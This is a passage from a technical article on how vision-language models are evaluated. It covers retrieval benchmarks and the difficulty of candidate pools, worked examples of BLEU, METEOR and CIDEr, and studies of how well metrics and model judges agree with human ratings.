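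The best model scored 27.1 and people scored 42.3. Before rescaling, these scores correspond to 64% and 71% of the pairs, so people disagreed on more than a quarter of them. This makes 42.3 the realistic target and shows that a single recorded answer is an unreliable standard.

A model that does better on the large random pool doesn't always do better on the comparison task. A small version of CLIP ranked the right inference first 30.6% of the time there, against 19.8% for UNITER, but on the comparison task it scored 21.3 and UNITER scored 22.9. Hessel and colleagues suspect that retrieval mostly tests whether a model can discard irrelevant inferences. In the comparison task, nearly all the inferences relate to the picture.

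### Pools that are too easy

A model can discard irrelevant answers by matching individual words to objects. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) tested the limits of this in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. A bag of words is a text's words without their order. They built more than 50,000 test cases in which a model must choose between a correct caption and one with the relations, properties or word order changed, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The models, including CLIP, often failed to tell the two apart.

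The same models did well on standard retrieval benchmarks, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that a model can do so without using word order or the relations between objects. If the correct caption is "the horse is eating the grass", hardly any others in a random pool of 1,000 will mention both a horse and grass, and none will have the grass eating the horse, so a model can find the right caption by matching words. A pool of 10,000 random captions would lower the score without testing anything new, because the extra captions are just as easy to discard. These models are also usually trained to match images with captions in large random batches, which does little to teach them word order or relations.

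Newer benchmarks include wrong answers that are harder to rule out. In one task of *MMLongEmbed* (2026), the model must find the video whose events match a written summary. In the hard version, the wrong videos are the correct video's footage played backwards or with half of it shuffled, so recognising the objects doesn't help. In the easy version, the wrong videos are three random ones, and the builders check that none of them also fits the summary.

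*CAST* (2026) replaces the large pool with ten candidate clips for each query about the next step in a procedure. These include up to three clips from other steps in the same video and up to three that look right but show a different person or object. Random guessing gives a recall@1 of 10%, much higher than in a pool of thousands, but the wrong clips are far harder to rule out.

Hard pools bring back false negatives. A clip of the woman fetching milk, from the same tea video, could reasonably follow the kettle boiling, yet it would count as wrong. Random pools have fewer such cases per hundred answers, which is partly why they stayed in use so long.

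### Retrieval that needs reasoning

Since 2025, several groups have built retrieval benchmarks meant to require more than matching words or objects. *ARK* (2026) explains that most earlier benchmarks used everyday pictures and put little weight on reasoning. Most of the new benchmarks report NDCG@10, which scores only the first ten results. If a query has one right document, the score is 1 when that document is first, 0.63 when it is second, 0.29 when it is tenth and 0 below that. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

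*MRMR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,435 queries that combine text with images, many from university-level exam questions. A document counts as relevant if it supplies a principle needed to answer the query. Depending on the part of the benchmark, the model must find web pages with background knowledge, the theorem needed to solve a calculation, or the rule that a described case breaks. The best overall score, 54.1, came from a text-only system that read machine-written captions in place of the images. The best system that processed the images directly scored 48.1.

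That second system, Ops-MM-Embedding, scored 67.4 on knowledge, 37.4 on theorems and 36.6 on contradictions. Zhang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that it matches meanings well but reasons poorly. They point out that the theorem and contradiction pools are smaller, which should make retrieval easier. The knowledge pool has 26,223 documents, the theorem pool has 14,257, and the pools for two of the contradiction tasks have 700 to 796.

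Negation, the third contradiction task, lowers the contradiction average. It uses recall@1 with a pool of only four: the model must pick the one false description of a picture from four short ones. Guessing would get 25% right, but Ops-MM-Embedding got 8%, and nearly every other system was also below 25%. These systems sort texts by how well they match an image, so a perfect one would put the false description last and score 0%. The low score probably reflects what retrieval systems are built to do more than a failure to recognize what is in the picture. Without Negation, the contradiction average is about 51 instead of 36.6, which leaves a smaller drop to explain.

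Scores on the two larger contradiction tasks can hide the opposite error. A query about a car driving too fast shares its subject with the rule on speed limits, so a system can find the rule without working out that the driver broke it. Zhang and colleagues also found such shortcuts in systems' mistakes. For a query showing an earthworm, the system ranked a document with a similar-looking picture of a nematode above one on the right topic.

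The score rose by 14.8 points when a large vision-language model first wrote out its reasoning and the system searched with that text instead of the query. The benchmark therefore partly tests reasoning that a separate model can do for the retrieval system.

*MM-BRIGHT* (Abdallah, Mounis and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and has about 2.5 million documents to search. For each query, annotators collected 20 web pages that were on the right subject but didn't answer the question, to make word matching less useful. This worked at least for BM25, a standard keyword method, which scored 8.5. The best text-only system scored 32.2 on queries without images, and the best system that used images scored 27.6 on queries with them.

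The difference of 4.6 points compares different systems on different questions, so it does not show that images make retrieval worse. The text-only task has its own set of queries. The image systems read only the first image of a query, while 47% of the queries with images have more than one, so Abdallah and colleagues say the scores understate what such systems could do. *BRIDGE* (2026), a system that turns the image and the question into a text search, later reached 29.7 on the image task.

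Pool size also varies by subject within MM-BRIGHT, with 8,890 documents for Salesforce and 338,291 for physics. The best text-only system scored 38.6 on Salesforce and 19.9 on physics, and some of that gap may come from the larger pool. Each query has only one to four relevant documents on average, so a useful page that no annotator opened counts as wrong. Another risk is that a system may have trained on the same public Stack Exchange threads. *MEMORA* (2026), a more recent system, excluded from its training data every thread that appears in the benchmark's documents.

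*CoVR-R* (2026) is closer to temporal prediction. The model gets a video and a written change to it, and must find the video that shows the result, including consequences the text doesn't mention. Recall@1 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 44.3% to 49.9% when the model first reasoned about what the change would cause. The paper also scores the written reasoning separately, from 0 to 10, using a checklist.

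## What do BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr reward when the answer is a sentence?

BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr score a written answer by how much wording it shares with one or more reference answers. Researchers created BLEU and METEOR for machine translation and CIDEr for image captions. None of these metrics uses the picture, so the scores depend heavily on the style and quality of the references (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025, *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*).

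Suppose the reference answer for the tea clip is "the woman pours the water into the cup". One model wrongly answers "the woman pours the water out of the cup", while another correctly answers "she fills her mug".

### BLEU: shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. BLEU-2 uses single words and word pairs, and BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four words. The calculation has three steps:

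1. For each length, find the precision, which is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in a reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. This is clipping, and it limits "the the the the" to three matches out of four, because the reference contains "the" three times.
2. Take the geometric mean of the precisions.
3. If the answer is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − reference length ÷ answer length). Without it, "the woman pours" would get full marks. With it, the BLEU-2 score is 0.19.

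The wrong answer has nine words, seven of which match, and eight word pairs, five of which match. It is longer than the reference, so there is no penalty:

BLEU-2 = √(7/9 × 5/8) = 0.70

"She fills her mug" shares no words with the reference and gets 0.

A good sentence that shares no four-word run with the reference gets a BLEU-4 of 0, because BLEU-4 is a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero. Researchers therefore normally add up the counts over the whole test set before dividing. This gives a usable average but doesn't show which sentences had no four-word match.

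### METEOR: matching word by word

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU ignores recall, here the share of the reference's words that the answer covers. Their metric pairs each word of the answer with at most one word of the reference. It matches identical words first, then words with the same stem, such as "pours" and "poured", and then synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of word meanings. From the precision *P* and recall *R* of these matches, it calculates:

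F = 10 × P × R ÷ (R + 9 × P)

score = F × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³)

The first formula gives recall most of the weight. The second lowers the score when the matches are scattered across many chunks. A chunk is a group of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. With several references, METEOR uses the one that gives the best score.

The wrong tea answer matches seven words of the reference in two chunks, "the woman pours the water" and "the cup". Its precision is 7/9 and its recall 7/8, so F is 0.86 and the METEOR score is 0.85. METEOR penalizes this mistake less than BLEU-2 does because the missing "into" is only one of the reference's eight words.

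Matching synonyms barely raises the correct answer's score. Even if the program matched "mug" with "cup", "she fills her mug" would score only 0.07. "Fills" here means the same as "pours the water into", but METEOR can match it with only one word.

METEOR's stemming does help with tense, which matters for temporal prediction. In *Prediction and Description of Near-Future Activities in Video*, Mahmud, Billah and colleagues (2019) describe events before they happen, but in the past tense, because the reference descriptions are in the past tense. If a model wrote "poured" where the tea reference has "pours", it would lose about a fifth of its BLEU-2 score and almost nothing on METEOR.

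### CIDEr: rare words count more

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed *CIDEr* to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people write about a picture. They distinguish this from how much people like the caption, since the most typical description is often not the one people judge best.

CIDEr reduces words to their stems and gives each n-gram a weight:

weight = share of the sentence's n-grams × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

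The logarithm makes common words count less. Suppose a benchmark has 100 clips and the words occur in the references with these invented counts.

| Word | Clips whose references contain it | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 0 |
| of | 50 | 0.69 |
| woman | 40 | 0.92 |
| into | 25 | 1.39 |
| water, she | 20 | 1.61 |
| cup | 10 | 2.30 |
| pours, out, mug | 5 | 3.00 |

CIDEr lists the n-gram weights of each sentence and computes the cosine similarity between the answer's list and a reference's list. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the sentences share no weighted n-grams. CIDEr does this for n-grams of one to four words, averages over the references for each length, and then averages the four results.

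The next table scores four answers against the single tea reference. The CIDEr column uses single words only.

| Answer | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr, single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The woman pours the water out of the cup" (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| "The woman poured the water into the cup" | 0.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "She pours the water into the mug" | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
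| "She fills her mug" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither BLEU-4 nor CIDEr clearly separates the wrong answer from the correct one, "she pours the water into the mug". CIDEr gives "the" no weight and penalizes "out" heavily, but on single words it still scores the wrong answer higher. Longer n-grams help the correct answer because it contains the unbroken run "pours the water into the", and it scores slightly higher on BLEU-4. If all longer n-grams had equal weight, the full CIDEr scores would be 0.57 for the wrong answer and 0.56 for the correct one.

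Most researchers now use a variant called CIDEr-D. The original CIDEr could give a high score to a long sentence that repeated a few likely words. CIDEr-D therefore clips repeated n-grams, penalises differences in length and drops stemming, so it distinguishes between tenses. It also multiplies the score by 10, and papers often multiply it by another 100, which makes the maximum 1,000 and scores above 100 common.

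ROUGE-L and SPICE often appear in the same tables. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both sentences, even with other words in between. SPICE turns each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations and compares the graphs.

### More references help, if people agree

Another reference can raise the score of a correct answer that uses different words. If a second person had written "she fills her cup", the BLEU-2 score of "she fills her mug" would rise from 0 to 0.71. The wrong answer would still get 0.70, because extra references can add matches without marking anything as false.

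In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) measured the effect on human-written captions by collecting one extra caption per test picture and scoring it as if a model had written it.

| Metric | 5 references | 40 references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.217 | 0.471 |
| METEOR | 0.252 | 0.335 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.484 | 0.626 |
| CIDEr-D | 0.854 | 0.910 |

The BLEU-4 score of human captions more than doubles with more references, so a BLEU-4 score means little unless you know how many references were used. CIDEr-D changes much less because it averages over the references, whereas BLEU gives full credit for a match with any one of them.

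That averaging suits captions of visible things, because people tend to agree on them. The COCO instructions made agreement more likely by ruling out descriptions of what might have happened in the past or future, or what a person might say. Benchmarks for temporal prediction and commonsense inference require such descriptions.

Suppose five people say what the woman will do next, and each names a different plausible action. A model that repeats one of these answers word for word gets full marks on BLEU and nearly full marks on METEOR, but only a fifth of the maximum on CIDEr if the five answers share no weighted words. Vedantam and colleagues give a similar case, in which most people describing a clip-art scene say which child is holding which ball, but one says that Mike is sad because Jenny is leaving in five days. This inference would score low on CIDEr because it shares almost no wording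 with the other descriptions.

### VisualCOMET

VisualCOMET, the benchmark of inferences about film stills, shows how the three metrics behave on such answers. For an event in a still, the model writes five sentences each about what happened before, what will happen after and what the person intends. In one example, a man is putting a platter on a table at a formal event. A model given the picture and a description of the event inferred that he had earlier been hired as a waiter, while a model without the picture treated him as a guest joining the meal.

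Each event has on average about four references for "before", four for "after" and two for "intent". The references average 4.8 words, so a typical one contains only one or two four-word sequences. This is presumably why the researchers used BLEU-2 instead of BLEU-4.

For 200 random pictures, three people also judged from the picture alone whether each generated sentence was likely, and the majority decided. The table shows the test results for five versions of a 2020 model, with the metrics multiplied by 100.

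| Model's input | BLEU-2 | METEOR | CIDEr | Judged likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.57 | 5.20 | 1.89 | 4.6% |
| Picture | 7.82 | 8.17 | 7.30 | 34.4% |
| Picture, after training to describe event and place | 9.33 | 10.12 | 10.82 | 38.2% |
| Event and place in words | 11.00 | 9.65 | 15.12 | 50.1% |
| Picture, event and place | 12.71 | 11.13 | 17.36 | 61.0% |
| Inferences written by people | – | – | – | 81.4% |

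BLEU-2 and CIDEr ranked the five versions in the same order as the human judges, and METEOR swapped two of them. So the metrics worked fairly well here for comparing versions of one model.

These metrics are much weaker as a measure of quality. People judged 61% of the best version's sentences likely, but its BLEU-2 score is only 12.71 out of 100, so many acceptable inferences must have shared few words with the references. Without a score for human-written inferences on the same metrics, a reader can't tell whether 12.71 is close to what a person would get.

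The version without any input writes the same stock sentences for every picture, and people accepted only 4.6% of them, which is 8% of the best version's acceptance rate. Yet its METEOR score is 47% of the best version's and its BLEU-2 score is 28%, because phrases such as "sit down at the table" share words with many references. Its CIDEr score is only 11% of the best version's, close to the human result, because CIDEr gives common phrases little weight.

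The judges called 19% of the human-written reference inferences unlikely, but a model that reproduced one of them would still get full credit for the match.

### A higher score from the same model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a decoding method uses these to produce a sentence. VisualCOMET's main results use nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of most likely words whose combined probability reaches 90%. Beam search keeps several likely partial sentences at each step and extends them, so its final sentences tend to be probable and similar to one another.

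The researchers tried both methods on the same trained models. The sampled BLEU-2 scores differ slightly from the main results because they come from a separate comparison. The share of distinct sentences is the number of different sentences divided by the number generated.

| Model's input | BLEU-2, sampling | BLEU-2, beam search | Distinct, sampling | Distinct, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
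| Nothing | 4.88 | 7.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Picture | 7.84 | 13.21 | 36% | 9% |
| Event and place in words | 10.49 | 18.97 | 47% | 24% |
| Picture, event and place | 11.76 | 19.81 | 52% | 26% |

Switching from sampling to beam search raised the best model's BLEU-2 score from 11.76 to 19.81 but halved its share of distinct sentences. Among the human-written inferences, 83% were distinct. The decoding method affected BLEU-2 more than the input did. With beam search, the model given only the picture scored 13.21, higher than the best model with sampling, although people had accepted only 34% of its sampled sentences, against 61% of the best model's.

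BLEU rises because references are likely to contain probable phrases. Clipping doesn't prevent this because it limits repetition only within a sentence. If the references for the tea clip include "add milk" and "take out the teabag", a model that writes "add milk" in five separate sentences gets full marks for each, even though it misses half of what people expected.

Some of the gain may be real, because a safer sentence is probably correct more often. The human check can't settle this because it covered only the sampled sentences. It would also have missed the repetition, since the judges rated each sentence separately and five copies of one likely inference would all pass. The researchers preferred sampling because their task calls for varied inferences. BLEU scores on such a task are comparable only if the models used the same decoding method, and they should be reported with the share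 of distinct sentences.

To compute VisualCOMET's ranking score, a program sorts the 50 candidates by the probability the model assigns to each. The score tests whether the model recognises a human inference, not whether it writes one.

Sentence metrics and ranking scores can disagree. When models were given only the picture at test time, one that had also trained on pictures alone scored 8.20 on BLEU-2 and 21.5% on ranking. Another, trained with descriptions of the event and place that were missing at test time, scored higher on BLEU-2 (8.80), METEOR and CIDEr but lower on ranking (17.35%). Nobody rated the sentences the second model wrote from pictures alone, so it is unclear which model was better.

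### When a model beats people

In change captioning, a model gets two pictures of a scene and must describe what changed. The survey by Sampat and colleagues lists BLEU-4 scores for one such benchmark, Spot-the-Diff, of 0.09 for the best model and 0.08 for people. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the model describes changes better than people do.

The scores come from *Learning to Describe Differences Between Pairs of Similar Images*, in which Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) introduced the benchmark of 13,192 pairs of frames from surveillance footage, with descriptions by crowdworkers. To get a human score, they collected three descriptions for each of 467 pairs and scored one against the other two. They tested their model both with a single sentence and with a full description of all the changes.

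| | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Model, one sentence | 0.343 | 0.221 | 0.140 | 0.085 | 0.286 |
| Model, full description | 0.289 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 0.062 | 0.260 |

The model scores higher than people only on BLEU-4, by about half a point out of 100, and only when it writes one sentence. When it writes full descriptions, as people did, it scores 0.062. The comparison is also rough because the model and people were scored on different sets of pictures.

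The human score is low because people describe different changes and use different words. In the same test on COCO pictures, people also scored 0.08 on BLEU-4 with three captions per picture, and 0.22 with five. A model can match such a score by learning the most common phrases and still make mistakes that a person rarely would. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that their models sometimes wrote "appeared" for "disappeared" or gave a car the wrong colour. One model wrote that a blue truck was gone when it had moved.

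BLEU can penalize a wrong answer only lightly when most of its words match the reference. If the reference is "the blue truck has disappeared", the answer "the blue truck has appeared" gets a BLEU-4 score of 0.67. The correct answer "a truck is gone" gets 0 because it shares only one word with the reference.

Spot-the-Diff also doesn't test whether a model can tell if anything changed, which a security guard would want to know first, because every pair contains a change. *Same or Not?* (2025) adds that the changes are mostly coarse, such as a car leaving the frame. Researchers nevertheless kept using the benchmark with the same metrics. *OneDiff* (2024), for example, scores its descriptions with BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and ROUGE-L.

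### Short answers from a fixed vocabulary

BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr work best when a correct answer can be worded in only a few ways. *Robust Change Captioning* (Park, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2019) introduced a dataset, CLEVR-Change, that comes close to this. It contains nearly 80,000 pairs of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. In half of the pairs, only the camera angle or lighting differs. In the other half, an object has also changed colour or texture, appeared, disappeared or moved.

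A program writes the captions from templates, describing the object and then adding a stock phrase such as "has disappeared" or "is no longer there". Each pair has at least five captions, so the references include most acceptable phrasings, and a mismatch usually means a mistake.

DUDA, the model introduced with this benchmark, had a BLEU-4 score of 0.473 on it and 0.081 on Spot-the-Diff. Real footage is harder than simple shapes, but the variety in how people word their captions must explain much of the difference.

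An average score can hide a failure even here. One baseline subtracts the two pictures pixel by pixel, which is of little use when the camera has moved. The table shows its CIDEr scores next to DUDA's.

| Pairs | Pixel baseline | DUDA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 112.3 |
| No change | 98.2 | 110.8 |
| Any real change | 36.2 | 94.6 |
| Colour | 4.2 | 120.4 |
| Movement | 18.0 | 56.4 |

The baseline gets two-thirds of DUDA's overall score, but it almost never describes a change of colour correctly. The unchanged pairs inflate its score because their references are a few stock sentences such as "no change was made". A model that wrote this every time would do well on the unchanged half of the benchmark.

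Because the captions are so regular, the researchers could also measure accuracy by using a program to extract the type of change from each of DUDA's sentences and comparing it with the true type. DUDA identified 73% of texture changes but only 45% of movements, and its most common mistake was to report no change. These figures are easier to interpret than a CIDEr score of 56.4, which combines the effects of wrong verbs, wrong objects and harmless differences in phrasing.

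Most benchmarks fall between CLEVR-Change and VisualCOMET in how much the answers can vary. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, still uses CIDEr for descriptions of traffic scenes, which have a limited vocabulary, though a wider one than a set of templates. For the tea clip, the metrics would be reasonable if the model had to complete "she pours the water into the ___" and the references listed "cup", "mug" and "teacup". If the model may write any plausible next event, a low score could mean a wrong prediction or just an unusual one.

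## Do text metrics agree with people, and does a model judge do better?

To test a text metric, researchers have people rate a set of answers and check how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Pearson's *r* uses the sizes of the scores, while Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ use only their order. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the scores and ratings rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.3 means that 65% of the pairs are in the same order.

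A metric's measured agreement with people depends on whether researchers correlate the scores of individual answers or the average scores of whole models. Suppose a metric gives right answers 0.4 on average and wrong answers 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. Models A, B and C answer 80%, 50% and 20% of a large set of questions correctly. Their average scores are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.32, so the correlation across models is 1. Across individual answers it is only about 0.2, so a metric that ranks these models perfectly can still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

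Some studies compare a metric with a model judge instead of with people. A high correlation then shows that the two automatic methods agree, but they could agree because they make the same mistakes.

### A correlation near zero and one of 0.77

Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about the same metrics. Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos (2025), in *GroundCap*, had people rate captions of film stills from 1 to 5, with three raters per caption. Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, collected 2,900 clips in which people ask a question aloud while filming, such as how many times they clapped. The table gives Pearson correlations, which for GroundCap use the ratings of overall quality.

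| | GroundCap | Face-to-face questions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Describe a film still in several sentences | Answer one question about a five-second clip |
| Unit | Individual captions | Average of each model |
| Yardstick | Human ratings | Share of answers a model judge accepts |
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.14 | 0.77 |

The tasks differ in how much a good answer can vary. A film still can be described well in many ways, while the answer to a question about clapping is a number. The reference answers to the face-to-face questions average seven words, of which the essential part averages 1.4. The GroundCap captions were also nearly all good. The three kinds that people rated averaged between 4.07 and 4.34 out of 5, so there was little difference in quality for a metric to detect.

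The 0.77 correlation is less impressive than it looks because the models ranged from 3.5% to 60.1% correct, and any metric that separates very weak models from decent ones would do well on such a range. Among the eight models that the judge marked correct at least half the time, the correlation between ROUGE-L and correctness, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.2. Qwen3-VL-8B had the most correct answers (60.1%) but a ROUGE-L of only 35.9, while VideoLLaMA2-72B was correct 50.8% of the time and had a ROUGE-L of 45.8. People scored only one point higher than one model on BLEU (17.4 against 16.4), although they were correct 87% of the time and the model 50%.

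The judge also used the same reference answer as the metrics, so an odd reference could lower both scores. The study therefore supports using ROUGE-L to roughly sort models on short answers, but it doesn't show that ROUGE-L agrees with people. For longer answers the evidence is mostly poor, as it was for the explanations in e-ViL.

### Right and wrong captions with nearly the same words

In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures*, Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics in October 2026 on captions by six recent models. Each model described 196 clips, most of them about ten seconds long. Each caption had a one-paragraph overview and a timeline of about four windows, each with its own description. Annotators accepted or corrected each part rather than scoring it, and labelled the errors in the parts they rejected. They accepted 752 overviews and rejected 392.

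A useful metric should score the accepted overviews higher than the rejected ones. Khedia and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted overview outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, where 0.5 is chance. They scored each overview against the approved descriptions of the same clip that came from the other models' captions.

BLEU-4 had an AUC of 0.510, and a simplified version of CIDEr had 0.528. Preferring the shorter overview gave 0.524. With only the annotators' corrections as references, BLEU-4 fell to 0.479.

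The corrections explain why. A typical corrected overview kept 93.5% of the words in the model's draft, and about a third of the corrections changed fewer than six words. One wrong detail in an 85-word paragraph barely affects its overlap with a reference. Two correct descriptions of the same clip may also share few phrases. The test is hard because annotators rejected a paragraph for a single material error.

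Averaging over each model again gave a higher figure, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 between BLEU-4 and the share of overviews accepted. With only six models, that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). Qwen3.8-27B ranked third on BLEU-4 but last with the annotators. The references included captions from Qwen3.8-Max, a larger model in the same family, and removing all Qwen captions dropped Qwen3.8-27B to fourth on BLEU-4.

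### Comparing meanings instead of words

Embedding scores are designed to give credit for a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word, sentence or picture. BERTScore computes an embedding for each word in its context, pairs each word in the answer or the reference with the most similar word in the other, and combines the similarities into precision, recall and F1. "Mug" can therefore earn credit for matching "cup". CLIPScore needs no reference answer because it measures the similarity between the embeddings of the caption and the picture.

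BERTScore values fall in a narrow range because a wrong word can have an embedding close to the right one's. In the face-to-face study, VideoChat answered 3.5% of the questions correctly and had a BERTScore of 85.2, while Qwen3-VL-8B answered 60.1% correctly and had 87.6. BERTScore also correlated less with the judge than ROUGE-L did (0.62 against 0.77).

CLIPScore has a clearer advantage when captions are long. Sarto and colleagues scored captions by InstructBLIP, an image model from 2023, on the COCO pictures, where the references have about ten words. CIDEr fell from 142.2 when the model's captions were also about ten words long to 2.8 when they were about 43 words long, which exaggerates any loss in quality. CLIPScore rose slightly, from 0.786 to 0.828.

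But captions written by people scored only 0.782 on CLIPScore, lower than the captions from either version of the model. CLIPScore also mostly ignores order, as the tests with the horse and the grass showed. A caption of the tea clip in which the woman boils the kettle before filling it would lose little of its score, because it would still name everything on screen.

### Checking a description event by event

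DREAM-1K, a benchmark for detailed video descriptions, scores precision and recall over events instead of words. A language model splits the description and the reference into short statements, each covering one event, then checks each statement against the other text. Precision is the share of events in the model's description that the reference supports. Recall is the share of events in the reference that the description contains.

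Suppose the reference for the tea clip has four events: the woman fills the kettle, switches it on, drops a teabag into a mug, and the kettle boils. A model writes that she fills the kettle, drops a teabag into a mug and adds milk. The reference supports two of these three events, so precision is 67%. The model covers two of the four reference events, so recall is 50%, and F1 is 0.57. Unlike BLEU, this method distinguishes invented events from missing ones.

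It still depends on the reference, so a true event that the annotator left out counts as invented. A description with all the right events in the wrong order can pass unless the statements mention order. One misreading can also count several times. In a clip from the October 2026 study, the camera moved towards some small balls, but Gemini 3.1 Pro described the balls as rolling towards the viewer. The annotator rejected all three windows of the timeline because of this.

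Khedia and colleagues found no sign that cautious models leave more out and invent less. Across the six models, omission and factual error rates had a correlation of −0.02. Among rejected windows alone, the association was strongly negative (−0.52), but this came from the selection. A window is rejected because it has at least one error, so a rejected window with no omission must contain another kind of error. Over all windows, the association was −0.01.

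### How well do model judges agree with people?

In GroundCap, ChatGPT-4o acted as a model judge. It saw each picture and some examples of human ratings, then rated the captions on the same scale people used. Its ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.78 with theirs, compared with −0.13 for METEOR. However, it exaggerated some differences. People rated human-edited captions 0.12 points above the best model's captions, while ChatGPT-4o rated them 0.37 points above.

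A model judge usually gives its score by generating a number from 1 to 5, choosing from about 100,000 possible word pieces. In *RIGEL*, Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) replaced the last stage of a small vision-language model, which makes this choice, with one that has only five outputs. They first trained the new stage to reproduce the model's own preferences among the five scores, then kept it fixed while training the rest of the model on human ratings. The final score is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.2, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

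The next table compares metrics on two tests of image captions. Composite is a set of human ratings. FOIL pairs each original caption with a copy that has one wrong word, and a metric passes if it scores the original higher, so chance is 50%. FLEUR is an earlier model judge that is given the picture but no reference captions.

| Metric | Kendall's τ with people (Composite) | Original caption preferred (FOIL) |
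|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 66.5% |
| METEOR | 0.39 | 78.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.38 | 82.5% |
| BERTScore | 0.30 | 88.6% |
| CLIPScore | 0.54 | 87.2% |
| FLEUR | 0.64 | 96.8% |
| RIGEL, no references | 0.64 | 98.7% |
| RIGEL, with references | 0.66 | 99.1% |

Even BLEU has a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings here, far above its result in GroundCap, probably because these captions are short and vary more in quality. RIGEL does less well on video captions. On VATEX-EVAL, a set of human ratings of such captions, its τ with one reference is 0.46, about the same as the 0.45 of G-VEval, a judge that had no such training. On cooking videos from YouCook2, G-VEval followed human ratings of factual accuracy more closely than RIGEL did, with a Pearson correlation of 0.72 against 0.65.

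On images, most of the method's agreement with people came from training on human ratings. On Flickr8K-Expert, another set of rated image captions, τ without references was 0.60 for the full method, 0.59 with the ordinary output stage, and 0.23 without the training on human ratings. On VATEX-EVAL, leaving out that training raised τ slightly, from 0.42 to 0.43.

People disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, which limits how closely any metric can follow them. In *VCRScore* (Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma, 2024), four people rated 600 captions twice, three months apart. Kendall's τ between a person's first and second ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.73. The ratings that Koyama and colleagues collected for training had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A judge with a τ of 0.66 may therefore be close to what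 one careful person would achieve, though the studies used different captions and rating scales.

### Judges that disagree

A benchmark normally uses one model as the judge, and changing the judge can change the ranking. In Pourreza and colleagues' main results, judged by Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B came first with 60.1% correct, ahead of GPT-4o at 58.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 58.1%. When LLaMA3-8B graded the same answers, Gemini came first with 66.4%, GPT-4o was practically level with it, and Qwen3-VL-8B was third with 64.7%.

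Pourreza and colleagues checked the judges on 300 of GPT-4o's answers. People accepted 64%, LLaMA3-8B 68%, Qwen3-8B 59% and Qwen3-32B 57%. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because they don't show whether the judge and the people accepted the same answers. People and LLaMA3-8B could disagree on anywhere from 4% to 68% of the answers and still produce these totals. A proper check would report how often each judge agreed with people on individual answers.

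In the audit by Piercy and colleagues, the judges from Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same answers average ratings that differed by up to 14.7 points on a 100-point scale. After the ratings were converted to right-or-wrong verdicts, the largest gap was 11.9 points. The choice of judge also reversed a ranking on the written answers for NExT-QA, where the Anthropic judge put the agent Deep Video Discovery ahead of Gaia, 58.6% to 55.5%, while the OpenAI judge put Gaia ahead, 55.2% to 48.0%.

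Judges can also agree on average ratings but differ on pass rates. The two judges gave Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers on EgoSchema average ratings of 58.2 and 58.0, but their pass rates differed by almost eight points. Scores typically vary by only 0.03 points when the scoring is rerun, but this stability doesn't show whether another judge would agree.

Judges may also favour answers from their own family of models. Khedia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to watch each clip and list the defects in its captions. It found an average of 1.19 defects in each of its own captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of the four other models it graded. Yet annotators had corrected 41.5% of Gemini's overviews, a larger share than for any of those four. Gemini's captions were the shortest, which leaves fewer statements to fault, but that can't easily explain its disagreement with the annotators.

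The judge's defect counts separated accepted from rejected overviews with an AUC of 0.558, which is better than BLEU but still weak. The comparison puts the judge at a slight disadvantage because it also counted defects in the timeline, while the annotators judged only the overview.

### Matching a free answer to an option

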